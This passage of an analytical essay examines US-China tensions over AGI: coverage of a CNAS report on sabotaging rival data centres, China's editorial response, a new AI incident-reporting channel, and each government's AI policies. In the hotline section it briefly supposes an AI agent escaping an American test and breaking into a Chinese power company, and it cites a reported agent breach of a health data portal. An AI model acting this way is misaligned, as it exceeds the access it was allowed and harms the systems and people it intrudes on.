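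The coverage made Stokes sound more eager than that. Wilkins introduced the line about sabotage by writing that the United States "could" do this, whereas TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* introduced the same line with "should". Both articles also said that Stokes assumed AGI was inevitable, although his report leaves the matter open. He had also discussed the report in public, and some of the blunter remarks that journalists attributed to the text may come from those discussions.

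The difference between "could" and "should" matters for stability because Chinese readers learned of the report largely through such coverage. Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, called the report "highly inflammatory" and wrote that talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure was indistinguishable from terrorism. It pointed out that Kurt Campbell, a co-founder of CNAS, later coordinated Asia policy in the White House, and warned that such ideas could become official policy when think-tank staff moved into government. It also noted that both countries have nuclear weapons.

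The editorial comes close to defending data centres as if they were cities. It warned that the global digital order would collapse if governments could label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat, and concluded that countries urgently needed to cooperate on AI. Because an editorial in a party newspaper is a public message, it is weak evidence of what China's leaders privately intend. But it shows that a rival can interpret a proposal to study intervention as a proposal to bomb.

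Data centres may already have been attacked for ordinary military reasons. TechRadar mentions in passing that Iranian missiles hit data centres belonging to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and knocked some American military systems offline. It gives no source, so the claim needs caution. If it is right, Iran struck commercial data centres during a war because they served American forces. That would make data centres easier to imagine as targets, but it would be almost no evidence of whether a state at peace would attack one to stop research.

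### The hotline

In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little cooperation followed. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Xi and President Trump agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to produce a "protocol", in particular to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors.

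After Xi's visit to Washington in September, both governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a further round of talks in or by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both announcements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" as his term for AI in general, so the American name does not show that the talks are about superintelligence in particular. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, Beijing's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", without adopting it.

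Neither government has announced what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. That is plausible after the attack on Hugging Face and Australia's report that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Triolo thinks each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

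Such a channel could prevent a war that starts when one state mistakes an accident for an attack. If an AI agent escaped from an American test and broke into a Chinese power company, the intrusion would look like an attack, and a quick explanation might keep China from retaliating. In the earlier example of twenty ambiguous events, convincing explanations for half of them would cut the risk of an attack from about 64 to about 40 per cent. The other state would have to believe the explanation, which could be difficult because a government that had ordered the intrusion would give the same one.

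A hotline for incidents does much less to reduce the risk of a preventive attack. A successful training run is not an incident, and no company would have to report it. The rival would fear the project's success, so a hotline could help only if officials used it to answer questions about research that neither government has yet agreed to discuss. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two governments' relationship allows.

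### Do the two governments act as if AGI would be decisive?

A government that expected the first state with AGI to dominate all others would probably guard its best chips and models closely, take charge of the leading projects, and prepare to stop its rival's projects. Neither government's public conduct fits this description well.

American statements come closer to treating a lead in AI as decisive. Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the US lead with China, but his administration allows Nvidia to sell H200 chips there in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Janet Egan and James Sanders think the sales threaten one of America's main advantages, according to CNAS's newsletter *Sharper* (2026). A president who believed that a small lead in AI would soon be decisive would probably not sell part of it for a share of the revenue, unless he also thought the sales would keep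 China dependent on American suppliers, as some supporters of the policy argue.

China's government has put more visible effort into spreading AI through the economy. Its August 2025 "AI Plus" plan set a target of more than 70 per cent use of AI devices and agents by 2027, and Ruby Scanlon of CNAS says the government is "really pushing this diffusion agenda". Chinese companies have also released powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If China's leaders expected a winner-takes-all breakthrough, they would have good reason to stop companies from giving these models away.

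Both policies have other explanations. A country with fewer advanced chips may release its models to win users and undercut American companies while it catches up. Beijing also blocked Meta from buying a company with Chinese founders that makes AI agents, so it does not regard the technology as freely exchangeable. Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum of CNAS think the Chinese Communist Party treats AI as central to its rivalry with the United States and is using every means to strengthen its own AI, including copying the abilities of American models. A government could do this because it considers AI very important, without expecting AGI to be decisive. These are also American readings of Chinese policy, and they would miss secret military work.

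McGuire's most important point about the risk of attack may be that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Katzke and Futerman identified this as the condition under which a lagging state would keep racing instead of attacking. The condition holds only while China believes it can catch up, and American companies' unreleased models make the true gap hard for Beijing to judge.
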